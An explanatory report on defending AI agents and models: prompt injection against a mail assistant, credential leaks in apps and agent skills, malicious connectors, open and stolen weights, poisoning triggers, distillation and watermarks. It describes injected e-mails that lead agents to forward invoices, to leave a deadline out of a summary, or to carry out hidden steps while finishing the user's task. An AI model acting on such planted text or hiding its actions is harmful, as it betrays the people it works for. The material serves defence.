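The theft in the mailbox example works only if the assistant can read the stranger's message, read the invoices, and send something outside the company. Removing any one of these abilities prevents it. The administrator could use one connection that reads the inbox but can't send, and a second that sends only drafts an employee has released. If the mail service doesn't offer permissions this fine, the builder has to enforce them in its own software, and the customer has to trust that it does.

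*Baseline Security Controls*, a list from the US research organisation RAND, recommends giving every application its own token with only the privileges it needs. With separate tokens, a company can switch off the assistant without disconnecting its calendar or accounting software. The list also recommends restricting which internal services and network resources a model can reach.

The access key should stay out of the model's input. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) points out that pasting a key into a chat copies it into systems designed to store and retrieve text, which makes it hard to say afterwards who could obtain it. The paper tests keeping the key in a separate vault. An injected instruction might then still misuse the connection while the assistant is running, but it couldn't reveal the key for a thief to use later.

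### Labelling outside content

A builder can label each piece of text with its source, so that a model trained to respect the labels gives an employee's request more weight than a sentence in an incoming e-mail. The provider's training matters most at this layer, but its effect depends on the builder applying the right labels.

*LivePI* (2026), a set of injection tests from May, found that instructions hidden in group-chat messages succeeded against every model tested. Instructions in e-mails succeeded only 2.0% to 20.0% of the time, depending on the model. In these tests, the agent software labelled tool results as tool results, but it passed messages from any member of the group to the model as if the user had written them. A better model would not have fixed the group-chat problem, because the messages reached the model without the information about who had written them.

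Correct labels make injection attacks less likely to succeed but don't rule them out. In a stricter design, one model without tool access reads outside mail and returns only fixed fields, such as the sender, amount and due date. A second model, which can use the tools, receives those fields but not the original message. This blocks most injected sentences, but the assistant can no longer respond to anything the fields leave out. It also doesn't detect false information, so if a stranger sends a false invoice with a plausible amount, the first model will still pass its details to the second.

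### Destinations and human approval

A rule that lets the assistant send attachments only to listed addresses works even when an attack goes undetected. The model can still generate a request to forward invoices to a stranger, but the builder's software or the company's mail server blocks it. The rule has to cover every way the assistant can send data out, including shared folders and web addresses it can open, because a request to a website can also carry data.

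The software can wait for a person's approval before taking actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, permanent deletions and messages to new recipients. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, warns that the quality of human review falls as its volume grows. Suppose the assistant sends 200 e-mails a day. An employee who spent 20 seconds checking each one would need more than an hour, and would soon approve them without looking. If only five go to new outside addresses, checking just those takes under two minutes.

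The approval screen should show the employee the recipient and attachments taken directly from the pending request, without relying on the model's description, which may leave out a harmful action. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition in which an attack generally counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it. Participants succeeded 8,648 times.

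In one scenario from the competition, a marketing e-mail contained instructions to mark a message about an important contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Neither a list of permitted recipients nor a rule about irreversible actions would have stopped this, because no data left the mailbox and marking a message as read is easy to reverse. The user would have missed the deadline. The builder could prevent this by denying the assistant permission to change a message's status, or by showing the complete list of unread mail beside the summary.

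### Keeping a record of actions

An employee can receive the summary they asked for even when the application has also followed injected instructions, so a completed task doesn't show that nothing went wrong. *INFUSE* (2026), a set of tests published in October, found that GPT-5 often treated injected instructions as a necessary step in the user's task and carried them out alongside the requested work. It completed the requested work in 94.3% of the attacked runs.

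To find out what happened, the company needs an action log that the model can't edit. The mail service has a record of which messages left the mailbox, and the builder has a record of which input came before each request. The company needs both, because the first doesn't show why the assistant sent a message and the second may not show whether the message was sent. Chu cites a test of logs from agent software in which every product lost at least 30% of the evidence needed to trace what caused an action. A builder should check, before an incident, that its log can link a sent message to the e-mail that prompted it.

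### What the Wake Forest study found about revoking access

If the company discovers the theft, its administrator can cancel the assistant's token for the mailbox. This prevents further losses, though it doesn't recall the invoices. The provider can't cancel the token. It can close the builder's account, which stops the assistant, but a thief who has copied the token can keep using it.

Cancelling access works only if the connection uses a credential and the server checks it. In *Mind your key*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that many builders had not met these conditions when connecting their own apps to a model. They collected 5,619 iPhone apps related to language models from the US App Store, sampled 1,092 of them, and kept the 444 that were free and had a model feature they could test. They routed each app's traffic through a computer, looked for credentials, and replayed the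 app's request with a harmless message to see whether the server would still answer.

In 282 of the 444 apps, or 64%, a stranger could use the model at the builder's expense. Of these, 54 sent the builder's own access key for the model, which anyone using the app could have copied. Another 136 sent a token for the builder's server, and the other 92 used a server that required no credential. Someone with the access key could also skip the builder's instructions and filters, and the provider would see only a request from an approved customer.

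Gao and colleagues told the builders and tested again after 90 days.

| Result after 90 days | Apps (of 282) |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 78 (28%) |
| Still exploitable | 66 (23%) |
| Server unreachable | 83 (29%) |
| Other errors or usage limits | 55 (20%) |

The paper's abstract reports that 72% of the apps remained exploitable, but its results support only 23%. The larger figure counts every app that the builder hadn't demonstrably fixed, including those whose servers had gone offline.

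The 66 remaining cases show why revocation needs planning. At least 31 were open servers, so the builder had no credential to cancel and had to add an access check. In 30 others, the token captured three months earlier still worked. Some tokens had no expiry date, one was valid for 100 years, and some servers did not enforce expiry dates.

*Developers beware* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the study was awaiting peer review when Wake Forest University publicised it in August. The study covers free apps, and half of the affected ones had 16 ratings or fewer, so large companies may do better. It tested access to models and did not examine prompt injection or mailboxes. But a developer that leaves its own paid account exposed may be no more careful with a token that gives access to a customer's mail.

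### How often do injections succeed?

The strongest models are now much harder to attack than those released up to July 2025. Bengio and colleagues reported that attacks on those earlier models succeeded about half the time within ten tries. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* and *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* report results for Anthropic's models, including some results from tests by the security firm Gray Swan. VentureBeat covers the Opus 4.6 results that Anthropic published in February 2026.

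| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Strong attacks, 1, 10 and 100 tries | 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, 200 tries | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Control of a graphical screen, 1 try | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, within 200 tries | 78.6%, or 57.1% with added safeguards | VentureBeat |
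| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test, 15 tries | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test, 15 tries | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |

The rows come from different tests, so only those within one test are directly comparable. Opus 4.6 was safe in one environment and failed most of the time in another, so a builder can't assume that a good result for coding carries over to a mailbox.

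Repeating an attack on Opus 4.5 made it more likely to succeed, but by less than if each try were independent. At a 4.7% success rate per try, 100 independent tries would succeed at least once 99% of the time. The actual figure was 63%, which suggests that some attacks would have failed however often the attacker repeated them.

Anthropic says that, in its tests of agents, Opus 5 improved most over Opus 4.8 in resisting prompt injection. Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is impressive, but if the scenarios were a random sample of attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%. The figure also comes from Anthropic's tests of its own software. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

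Many products use older or cheaper models. *INFUSE* tested 19 models, including several small and older ones, and found that on average 19.6% of attacks succeeded according to an AI judge, or 15.4% according to fixed checks. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, which a stranger writing to a company wouldn't know. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound for attacks within a single exchange.

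Even a low attack success rate matters for a mailbox because anyone can write to it. If an attacker sent 15 messages to each of 1,000 companies and the 2.0% rate for Opus 5 held, about 20 companies would be affected. The number might be smaller, since most real attackers are probably less skilled than Gray Swan's. Limits on permissions and recipients would reduce the damage at those companies because they still work after the model fails.

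### Attacks with no published defence

Chu reviewed 116 papers on the security of AI agents, published between January 2021 and April 2026, and sorted them into a grid. The seven rows are parts of an agent system: the model, its planning, memory, tools, communication with other agents, the supply of outside components, and governance. The four columns show how long an attack takes to take effect, from immediately to long after someone has hidden it in the model's training.

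Chu found no published defence in seven of the 28 cells, and three of those seven contained documented attacks. One of the three covers outside components whose effects carry over into a later session. For example, an add-on might leave a note in the assistant's memory in March that changes how the assistant handles invoices in May. Chu also found that none of ten common security tests covers attacks that last beyond one session, so a builder that buys protection against them has no standard way to check whether it works.

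The count of seven is approximate. Chu sorted the papers without a second person to check, and doesn't claim that any cell's count is more precise than to within one paper. The review covers at most 18 papers on defences and leaves out most of the unpublished defences that companies use. A cell with a defence in it may also be poorly protected, because Chu recorded what each defence was said to cover, not how well it performs. The finding is best read as showing where researchers have worked, which is mostly on immediate attacks.

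This is a reason to protect the mailbox with limits that apply at the moment of action. A list of permitted recipients stops the application from forwarding invoices to anyone else in May, whether an e-mail that morning or a note from March prompted the attempt.

### Connectors and add-ons from unknown authors

The assistant's builder may not have written the code that links it to the mailbox. The builder can use a connector, a ready-made program that links a model to a service, often through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The builder can also install skills, which are packages of instructions and code that an agent uses to do a particular task. Each connector or skill adds another author whose code may run with all the agent's access.

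MCP lets one connector work with many agents, but it doesn't ensure that the connector's author is trustworthy. According to Chu, an agent can't distinguish a malicious MCP connector from a legitimate one, and a tool's description, which goes into the model's input, can contain hidden instructions. Chu's examples include a real connector for the e-mail service Postmark that leaked messages by blind copy. Checking incoming mail for injected instructions wouldn't have stopped the leak, because the connector itself was sending the copies.

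In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined a random sample of 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on SkillsMP, a large open marketplace. They searched the sample for signs of credentials, ran the suspicious skills in isolation with fake credentials, and had reviewers classify the results. They found 520 skills that leaked credentials, 437 through carelessness and 83 maliciously, so about one in 205 of the sampled skills was malicious. They looked only for credential problems, so they would have missed skills that did harm in other ways.

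The most common mistake was leaving in a line of test code that prints a credential. In ordinary software the printed text may stay on the programmer's screen, but agent software passes it to the model, so anyone who can question the agent may be able to get the credential. A marketplace that scans only code would miss many leaks, because in 76.3% of cases the reviewers had to read the written instructions and the code together to find the leak.

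After Chen and colleagues reported their findings, the marketplace removed all 83 malicious skills, and programmers fixed 91.6% of the cases where they had written a credential into the code. But anyone can copy a skill and republish it. Credentials removed from 107 original projects remained in more than 50 copies, and one malicious program appeared in 70 projects under 15 names. A credential's owner therefore has to cancel it even after it has been removed from the original code.

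Registries like this one can respond to reports and remove bad skills, but their size makes it difficult to check each one. By August SkillsMP offered more than 1.6 million skills, according to Wake Forest News' *AI agents are all the rage*, over nine times as many as in the study's February snapshot. Zhang, who co-wrote the study, wants a safety standard for developers, a tool that checks skills, and a regulation or contract that gives users some assurance.

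Digital signatures can show who published a connector and that nobody has altered it since. A manifest lists an agent's components with a fingerprint of each, which lets the software halt at startup if one has changed. Chu recommends both, along with an isolated environment for each connector and a log of its actions, but notes that signing requires wide adoption and that manifests have no agreed standard. A signature also doesn't show what the code does. An attacker who takes over an honest author's account can publish a signed malicious version, and some connectors can change their tool descriptions after the customer has approved them.

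The customer's administrator can reduce this risk by allowing only named connectors, in versions that someone has checked, and by turning off automatic updates. The customer then has to check and install security fixes itself, which a small business may not have the staff to do.

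## What does layering lose when a model can be copied and has no physical boundary?

Permissions, filters and logs only work when the model runs on a computer the attacker doesn't control. Someone with a copy of the model can run it without these safeguards, and the provider can't take the copy back.

### How a model differs from a reactor

A nuclear reactor stays in one place, with its fuel inside metal tubes, a steel vessel and a containment building, and nobody can duplicate it by copying a file. The five levels of defence in nuclear safety depend on this, because they are designed around how a single accident progresses at a single site.

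Ee and colleagues recommend defence in depth for AI but advise against copying the nuclear version directly, partly because AI systems vary far more than reactors in their design and in how they fail. Reactors come in relatively few well-understood designs, and in a severe accident the core usually melts and then radioactive material escapes, so engineers know where to put the barriers. The same AI model might help write a fake bank message and also help search for a flaw in the bank's website, and a barrier against one use may do nothing to stop the other.

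Reactors are also mostly hardware. Engineers can estimate from experience how often a pump breaks, and a spare pump helps because two pumps seldom break in the same hour. But a software fault is present in every copy of the program. A second copy of a classifier protects against a broken server, but it will misclassify the same requests as the first.

Operators can also shut a reactor down, which stops the chain reaction and gives them a known condition to aim for. Shutdown did not prevent the accident at Fukushima, where the fuel still needed cooling. A provider can similarly switch off a model on its own servers or go back to an older version, but neither step affects a copy on somebody else's machine.

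Even a hosted model has no equivalent of a nuclear reactor's containment building, because it is useful only if requests and answers can get in and out. In 2026, AI agents under test reached external computer systems, including those of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to the German broadcaster DW.

Copying also makes it more likely that someone will remove a model's safeguards. Suppose 1,000 people download a model and each independently has a 99% chance of leaving its safeguards in place. The chance that all of them do is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. If even one person removes the safeguards and publishes the altered version, attackers can use that version without having the skill to remove the safeguards themselves.

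### From guarding a perimeter to checking every request

Ee and colleagues propose cybersecurity as a better guide. AI developers face conditions similar to those in cybersecurity, where systems change quickly, attackers look for weak points, and defenders were learning of about 20,000 new vulnerabilities in common software each year when their paper came out in 2023.

Companies once protected their networks mainly at the perimeter. A firewall kept strangers out, and the systems behind it accepted most requests without further checks. Then employees began working from home on their own devices, and companies moved their data to cloud services, which left much of what they had to protect outside the firewall. Many adopted zero trust, in which a system checks the identity and permissions behind every request, wherever it comes from.

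The provider's own app is a perimeter, but much of the model's use happens outside it, in third-party products. A classifier that checks every request, whichever product sent it, applies the zero-trust idea to the model, and a mail service that checks an assistant's permission before each message does the same for the model's tools.

But zero trust needs a checkpoint that the user can't bypass. A bank can refuse a payment because it runs the computer that makes the payment. A person running a model on their own machine faces no such checkpoint. Leaked data is the closer parallel in cybersecurity. A company can't recall customer records that have leaked onto the internet, so it resets passwords and warns customers.

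Security specialists also have a principle called "assume breach", which means planning as though attackers will get in. Ee and colleagues consider it compatible with layering. For a model, it would mean planning for a time when anyone can have a given ability, regardless of what the developer of the first model to have it intended.

Cybersecurity is not a reassuring model for AI developers. Its practitioners have more experience with adversaries who adapt, but they have been defeated many times. Ee and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners use "defence in depth" in several overlapping ways, and that the lack of one robust framework could look like a failure of the whole industry, but they argue that the variety reflects how fast the systems and threats change. They also describe the SolarWinds attack, in which attackers linked to Russia used a software supplier's updates to get past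 standard defences and infect 18,000 companies.

### Published weights

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't impose classifiers, account checks or monitoring on people who run their own copies. If it finds a weakness in the model's refusals, it can publish a corrected version, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep it. A site such as Hugging Face can delete a harmful version, which stops many casual users from getting it, but people who have already downloaded it can post it elsewhere.

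Some of the layers return for the largest models because of their size. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese summary of an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, describes running Kimi K3, a leading open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on one's own machine as impractical. Many users therefore rent access from a hosting company, which can run classifiers and keep logs as a platform does for a closed model. Such intermediaries carry a lot of traffic. RedMonk cites an estimate that Chinese models, which include most of the strongest open ones, rose from 4.5% of business use on OpenRouter in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026.

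But the user chooses the host. Someone planning a fraud can pick a host that checks nothing, or rent a server and install the model there, so a host's safeguards work mainly against people who don't look for a way around them.

Licences offer even less protection. Alibaba restricts commercial use of its largest Qwen 3.8-Max model, and Moonshot tightened its terms between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. These terms matter to a company that the supplier could sue, but hardly to a criminal. Lawyers also disagree about whether copyright covers weights.

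Copied models can also put honest users at risk, because an altered copy may contain a hidden trigger. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data made a model produce unwanted outputs in response to particular prompts. A small business that downloads an altered model from an unknown publisher is unlikely to find such a trigger and has no provider monitoring the model's behaviour.

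### Can developers build lasting safeguards into the weights?

Because a copy includes only the model's weights, researchers have tried to make the safeguards in them harder to remove. One method, unlearning, trains a model to suppress dangerous knowledge. Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse it. So few examples could hardly teach a model a field of biology from scratch, so unlearning probably hides much of the knowledge without removing it.

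Another method changes how the model internally represents a concept such as violence. People who know how to fine-tune a model can often undo that too.

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data works better, because it leaves the model with less hidden knowledge for a few examples to bring back. To restore the ability, somebody would have to find the missing material and train the model on it. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that filtering prevents misuse of open-weight models more robustly. It may work better against complex harms that require specialised knowledge, such as help with developing weapons, than against simple ones, such as offensive text.

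Training data sets are so large that a developer can't be sure its filtering has caught everything. A user can paste a missing document into the prompt, and a capable model may be able to work from it. Some knowledge is too useful to leave out. For example, a model has to recognise software flaws to help repair them. Filtering wouldn't stop the fake bank message either, because writing it takes no more skill than writing a polite business letter.

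Bengio and colleagues described the safeguards for open-weight models as immature in November 2025. A developer can still fine-tune a model for harm before release, as an attacker would, to find out what an altered version could do. OpenAI ran such a test before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. The test matters more for open weights than for a hosted model, because the developer can't correct a mistake by switching the model off.

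### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a closed model's weights can do everything that someone with an open model can, and the stolen model may be more dangerous than an open one. A developer that expects to keep a model on its own servers can leave risky knowledge in it and rely on classifiers to block the answers, but a thief gets the knowledge without the classifiers. Fewer people gain access than with an open model, unless the thief publishes the weights, and a government that stole a model for its own attacks would have reason to keep it secret.

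As of December 2025, nobody had publicly documented a confirmed theft of a model's weights. A careful theft might go unnoticed, though, because copying the weights leaves the original in place.

The layers that help most act before the copy is complete, such as limits on which employees can reach the weights and on how much data can leave the machines that store them. Limiting outgoing data works because the weights are so large. A model with 2.4 trillion parameters, the size of the largest Qwen 3.8-Max, takes up 2.4 terabytes at one byte per parameter. At ten megabytes a second, copying it takes almost three days, which leaves that long for an alarm to detect it. This limit is the closest thing a model has to a physical barrier, and each platform that runs the model on its own machines needs one too.

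### Distillation

Distillation means training a new model on an existing model's answers, which copies abilities without copying the model file. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but a competitor can also do it against the provider's rules.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude. Together they had more than 16 million exchanges with it through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

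| Laboratory | Exchanges | Abilities it sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, coordinating tools |

Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

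That averages roughly 700 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily reach. The individual requests also looked ordinary. In Anthropic's example, the user asks the model to act as an expert data analyst, and the pattern is visible only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Resellers made the pattern harder to find. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. Such networks also spread their traffic across Anthropic's API and several cloud platforms, so no single company could observe all of it.

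The provider's layers can act only while the other company is collecting answers, because closing its accounts afterwards doesn't take back the answers it already has. The new model has its own weights, so it doesn't automatically inherit Claude's refusals, and Anthropic argues that such models are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards. This is plausible, but the announcement reports no tests of the finished models, and a laboratory can train its own refusals. DeepSeek apparently did want some restrictions, since Anthropic believes DeepSeek used Claude's answers to teach its models to steer away from politically censored subjects.

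Anthropic competes with these laboratories, and its announcement also argues for export controls on chips. Anthropic attributed the campaigns using IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, observations by industry partners. Outsiders cannot check this evidence. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress depends on distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

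In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave early evidence that new methods had cut the data harvested through distillation by around 90% to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* explains that the safeguards restrict access to Claude's reasoning, the text it generates before answering, and make it harder for resale networks to probe the model repeatedly. Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts. It named Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, among the companies that had tried to distil Claude. Z.ai did not immediately comment.

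A 99% cut to a campaign as large as MiniMax's would still leave about 130,000 exchanges, close to the 150,000 that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek. The comparison is rough because Anthropic measured the reduction in units of reasoning text, not exchanges. Whether the remaining exchanges would matter depends on how much DeepSeek gained from its own, and Anthropic has not disclosed that.

The table shows what remains of each layer in the three kinds of copy.

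| Layer | Published weights | Stolen weights | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | In the file, but removable | In the file, but removable | Only what the new developer trains |
| Gaps from filtered training data | Remain until someone fills them | Remain, if the developer filtered | Depend on the new developer's data |
| Provider's classifiers, account checks and monitoring | Gone, though a host may add its own | Gone | Work during the collection of answers, then gone |
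| Switching off the model | Only on sites and hosts that cooperate | Not possible for the thief's copy | Up to the new developer, if it keeps the weights private |
| Checks by mail services and banks | Remain | Remain | Remain |

### How far do open-weight models trail closed ones?

A closed model's safeguards can delay the spread of an ability only until an open model matches it. In *Open-weight models*, the research organisation Epoch AI reported on 29 May 2026 that open models had lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its earlier estimate was three months. Epoch AI measures the lag on an index that combines many tests, and compares the current gap of eight points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

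For hacking and computer defence, the lag seems to be longer. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. It roughly matched a closed model from February 2026 on narrow tasks, and one from November 2025 on longer attacks against simulated networks. AISI had previously measured a lag of six to ten months, so the gap had narrowed. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model in this field at its release, but significantly weaker than the best closed US models. Barry later measured its successor, GLM-5.3, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

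In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) gives the most recent general figures, counting the days since a public closed model first reached the same score.

| Open-weight model | What the test measured | Lag | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best available, January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber, narrow tasks | 4 months | AISI |
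| GLM-5.2 | Cyber, simulated networks | 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo, the best US model | General ability | 175 days at release, 177 days on 3 December | Raschka |

The Kimi model has two lag figures because the lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. The figure at release shows how long only closed models had that level of ability.

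All these figures compare public models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. Developers can also tune a model to do well on public tests, which would make the lag look shorter than it is in real work.

Tom's Hardware reported in late November that Chinese models' lag might grow to nine months, because the US has restricted their developers' access to chips and American companies have made distillation harder. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag doesn't rule this out, because its weights came out on 4 November and Moonshot probably did much of the training before Anthropic announced its new defences.

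### What the lag gives defenders

Suppose a new closed model can find a kind of software flaw that earlier models missed. (The numbers for the defenders' work are invented.) A software company needs seven days to get approved access, 30 to search its product and 30 to write and test the repair, which is then ready on day 67. After that, half of the remaining customers install it every 30 days. The share still exposed when an open model catches up is

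0.5^((lag − 67) / 30)

for any lag longer than 67 days.

| Lag | Time for customers to install the repair | Customers still exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 64 days | None, the repair is three days late | 100% |
| 4 months (120 days) | 53 days | 29% |
| 7 months (210 days) | 143 days | 4% |

The lag protects these customers only after the preparation is done. A two-month lag does not protect them at all, while lengthening the lag from four months to seven cuts their exposure by about six sevenths. Giving defenders earlier access has the same effect as a longer lag. If the provider lets the software company use the model 30 days before its public release, exposure at a four-month lag halves to about 15%. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that the narrowing gap leaves defenders less time to prepare.

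The calculation assumes that criminals can't use the closed model in the meantime, but they may get access through stolen accounts or weakly protected products. It also covers only one flaw. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber ability in April 2026, with the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If open models lag by four to seven months, they would reach that level between August and November, although a large jump may take longer to match. Meanwhile, newer closed models keep finding more flaws for defenders to fix.

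The delay helps less against other harms. A software fix can't stop customers from believing a fake bank message. Some defences against biological weapons, such as new vaccines or better ventilation in public buildings, may take years, so a delay of a few months would cover only the start of the work.

### The benefits and costs of openness

Hugging Face's staff first asked leading closed models to help investigate the July 2026 intrusion, but the models' built-in safeguards blocked the requests, according to @IT. An investigator's questions about malicious code can look much like an attacker's. The staff then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they ran it on their own machines, so neither the attacker's data nor the credentials mentioned in it left the company.

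Open weights also have everyday advantages. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) mentions that users can adapt the models to their needs and collaborate more easily. A hospital can keep patient records on its own computers, and researchers can examine a model without the developer's permission. Open models are also cheaper to use. Kimi K3 costs about half as much as Claude Opus 4.8 and a third as much as Claude Fable 5, according to RedMonk's analysis.

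The main drawback is that everyone has the same freedom, including people who make AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and no developer can withdraw the modified image generators these people use.

People disagree about whether open models help attackers or defenders more in computer security. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, as saying that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, calls this overstated and argues that developers shouldn't publish dangerous capabilities, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week and a hospital can't. The calculation above supports him where repairs reach users slowly. Delangue's argument is stronger for organisations like his own, which have the staff and computers to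 use an open model as soon as it appears.

Companies have commercial reasons for their positions too. In late July the White House suggested banning American companies from using Chinese models, and Nvidia's chief executive published a letter against restrictions on open models. By the end of that week, 235 companies had signed the letter. Nvidia sells the chips that such models run on. Anthropic, which has consistently warned about the risks of open weights, sells access to closed models.

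Defenders of open release also argue that a new model adds little risk if a similar one is already available. The argument is often fair for a single release, but small increases compound. If ten successive releases each raise the level of freely available ability by 5%, the total increase is 63%. A developer should therefore also compare its model with what was available a year earlier.

Developers can also delay publication of the weights. RedMonk finds that the gap between announcing a model and publishing its weights has generally grown, and that the reasons have shifted from safety reviews to business concerns. Even a delay for commercial reasons lets the developer offer the model on its own servers first, see how people misuse it, and test fixes to its refusals while the developer can still switch the model off. Researchers and small companies wait longer for the weights, but defenders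 get more time to install their fixes.

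## What can still be done once an output has left every AI platform?

Any current model can write a fake bank message, and once the sender has copied it to a phone, no AI company can block it. But investigators may be able to trace a text or image to the model that produced it. A mobile network or a bank can also stop a fraud without knowing that a model was involved.

### Signed records, watermarks and detectors

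A signed provenance record is a statement, attached to a file, of how the file was made or edited. Most such records follow the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The software that makes or edits an image lists what it did, adds a code calculated from the file's exact contents, and signs the result with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature, and the check fails if the file has changed. According to Darapaneni and colleagues, the record is evidence only when it is present, because adding one is optional and screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove it.

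A watermark is part of the content itself. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes the text watermark that Google uses in Gemini and on which Anthropic based its own. A model normally calculates a probability for each possible next word, and the software draws one at random using those probabilities. To add the watermark, the software draws several candidates and scores each using a secret key and the preceding words. It then compares the candidates in pairs, keeping the higher-scoring one each time, until one remains to go into the text. Someone with the key can later recalculate the scores and check whether they are higher than chance would produce.

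The check needs a fairly long text. Suppose each word scores 0 or 1, and that 50% of words score 1 in ordinary text but 60% do in watermarked text (these numbers are invented). A watermarked message of 25 words would typically score 15, but an ordinary message of the same length would score at least that by chance about one time in five. A watermarked article of 400 words would typically score 240, and an ordinary article of the same length would score at least that less than once in 20,000. The fake bank message is only a sentence or two long, so a text watermark is unlikely to identify it.

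Fingerprints and trained detectors don't require a mark. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from how an image looks or a recording sounds, which somebody checks against a register. A trained detector is a classifier that looks for statistical differences between human and AI output.

| Method | What a positive result shows | Common causes of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Signed record | Which software signed the file, and that nobody has altered it since | Screenshots, re-saving, most uploads |
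| Watermark | The content probably passed through a particular company's model | Short texts, rewriting, translation, cropping |
| Fingerprint | The file closely resembles one in a register | Unregistered files, confusion between similar originals |
| Trained detector | The content resembles typical AI output | Deliberate alteration |

None of these methods detects fraud. A real bank may write its messages with Claude, and they would carry the same watermark as a criminal's. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* notes that text a person wrote can also carry the mark if Claude proofread or translated it.

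According to Anthropic, the watermark doesn't identify the user either. Nemecek and colleagues point out that outsiders can't confirm this, because a company could secretly give each customer a different key and identify the customer by testing which key matches the watermark. If Anthropic is right, an investigator who finds a watermark learns which company's model to ask about, and then depends on any records the company or its customer has kept.

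### How well do the marks survive editing?

Text watermarks of this kind largely survive light editing but not a thorough rewrite, and translation weakens them considerably. When Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of Google's method on two open-weight models, detection in code was close to chance. Code often allows only one sensible next word, so the software has few places to hide a signal.

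*Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) tested whether a watermark or fingerprint could lead back to a signed record that an image file had lost. At least one of the two methods worked on 69% of the altered copies. Each worked on some copies where the other failed, which is a reason to use both. But adding a watermark changed one standard fingerprint so much that 62% of images no longer matched their own stored fingerprints. A company that uses both methods therefore has to calculate the fingerprint after it adds the watermark.

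False matches are also a problem. One family of watermark detectors found a mark in 5.9% to 15.3% of unmarked images, so Kazempourradi and colleagues advise checking for the specific hidden code one expects. With fingerprints, the risk grows with the size of the register. If each comparison has a one in ten million chance of a false match, looking up one image in a register of ten million produces one false match on average, which could lead someone to attribute the image to the wrong source.

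The watermark tests covered ordinary changes such as resizing and compression, but the paper cites a proof that a deliberate attacker can remove invisible watermarks from an image's pixels. Watermarks are therefore more useful for labelling what most people post than for catching someone who wants to hide an image's origin.

Even ordinary edits such as cropping can defeat a company's detector for its own AI images. According to The Next Web's *Meta’s AI detector can’t catch its own cropped fakes*, Reuters made 40 images with Meta's generator, and Meta's detector recognised all of them. After Reuters cropped them to between a third and a half of their size, the detector missed 55%. Meta said the detector was still a preview.

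### How many generators and platforms support marking?

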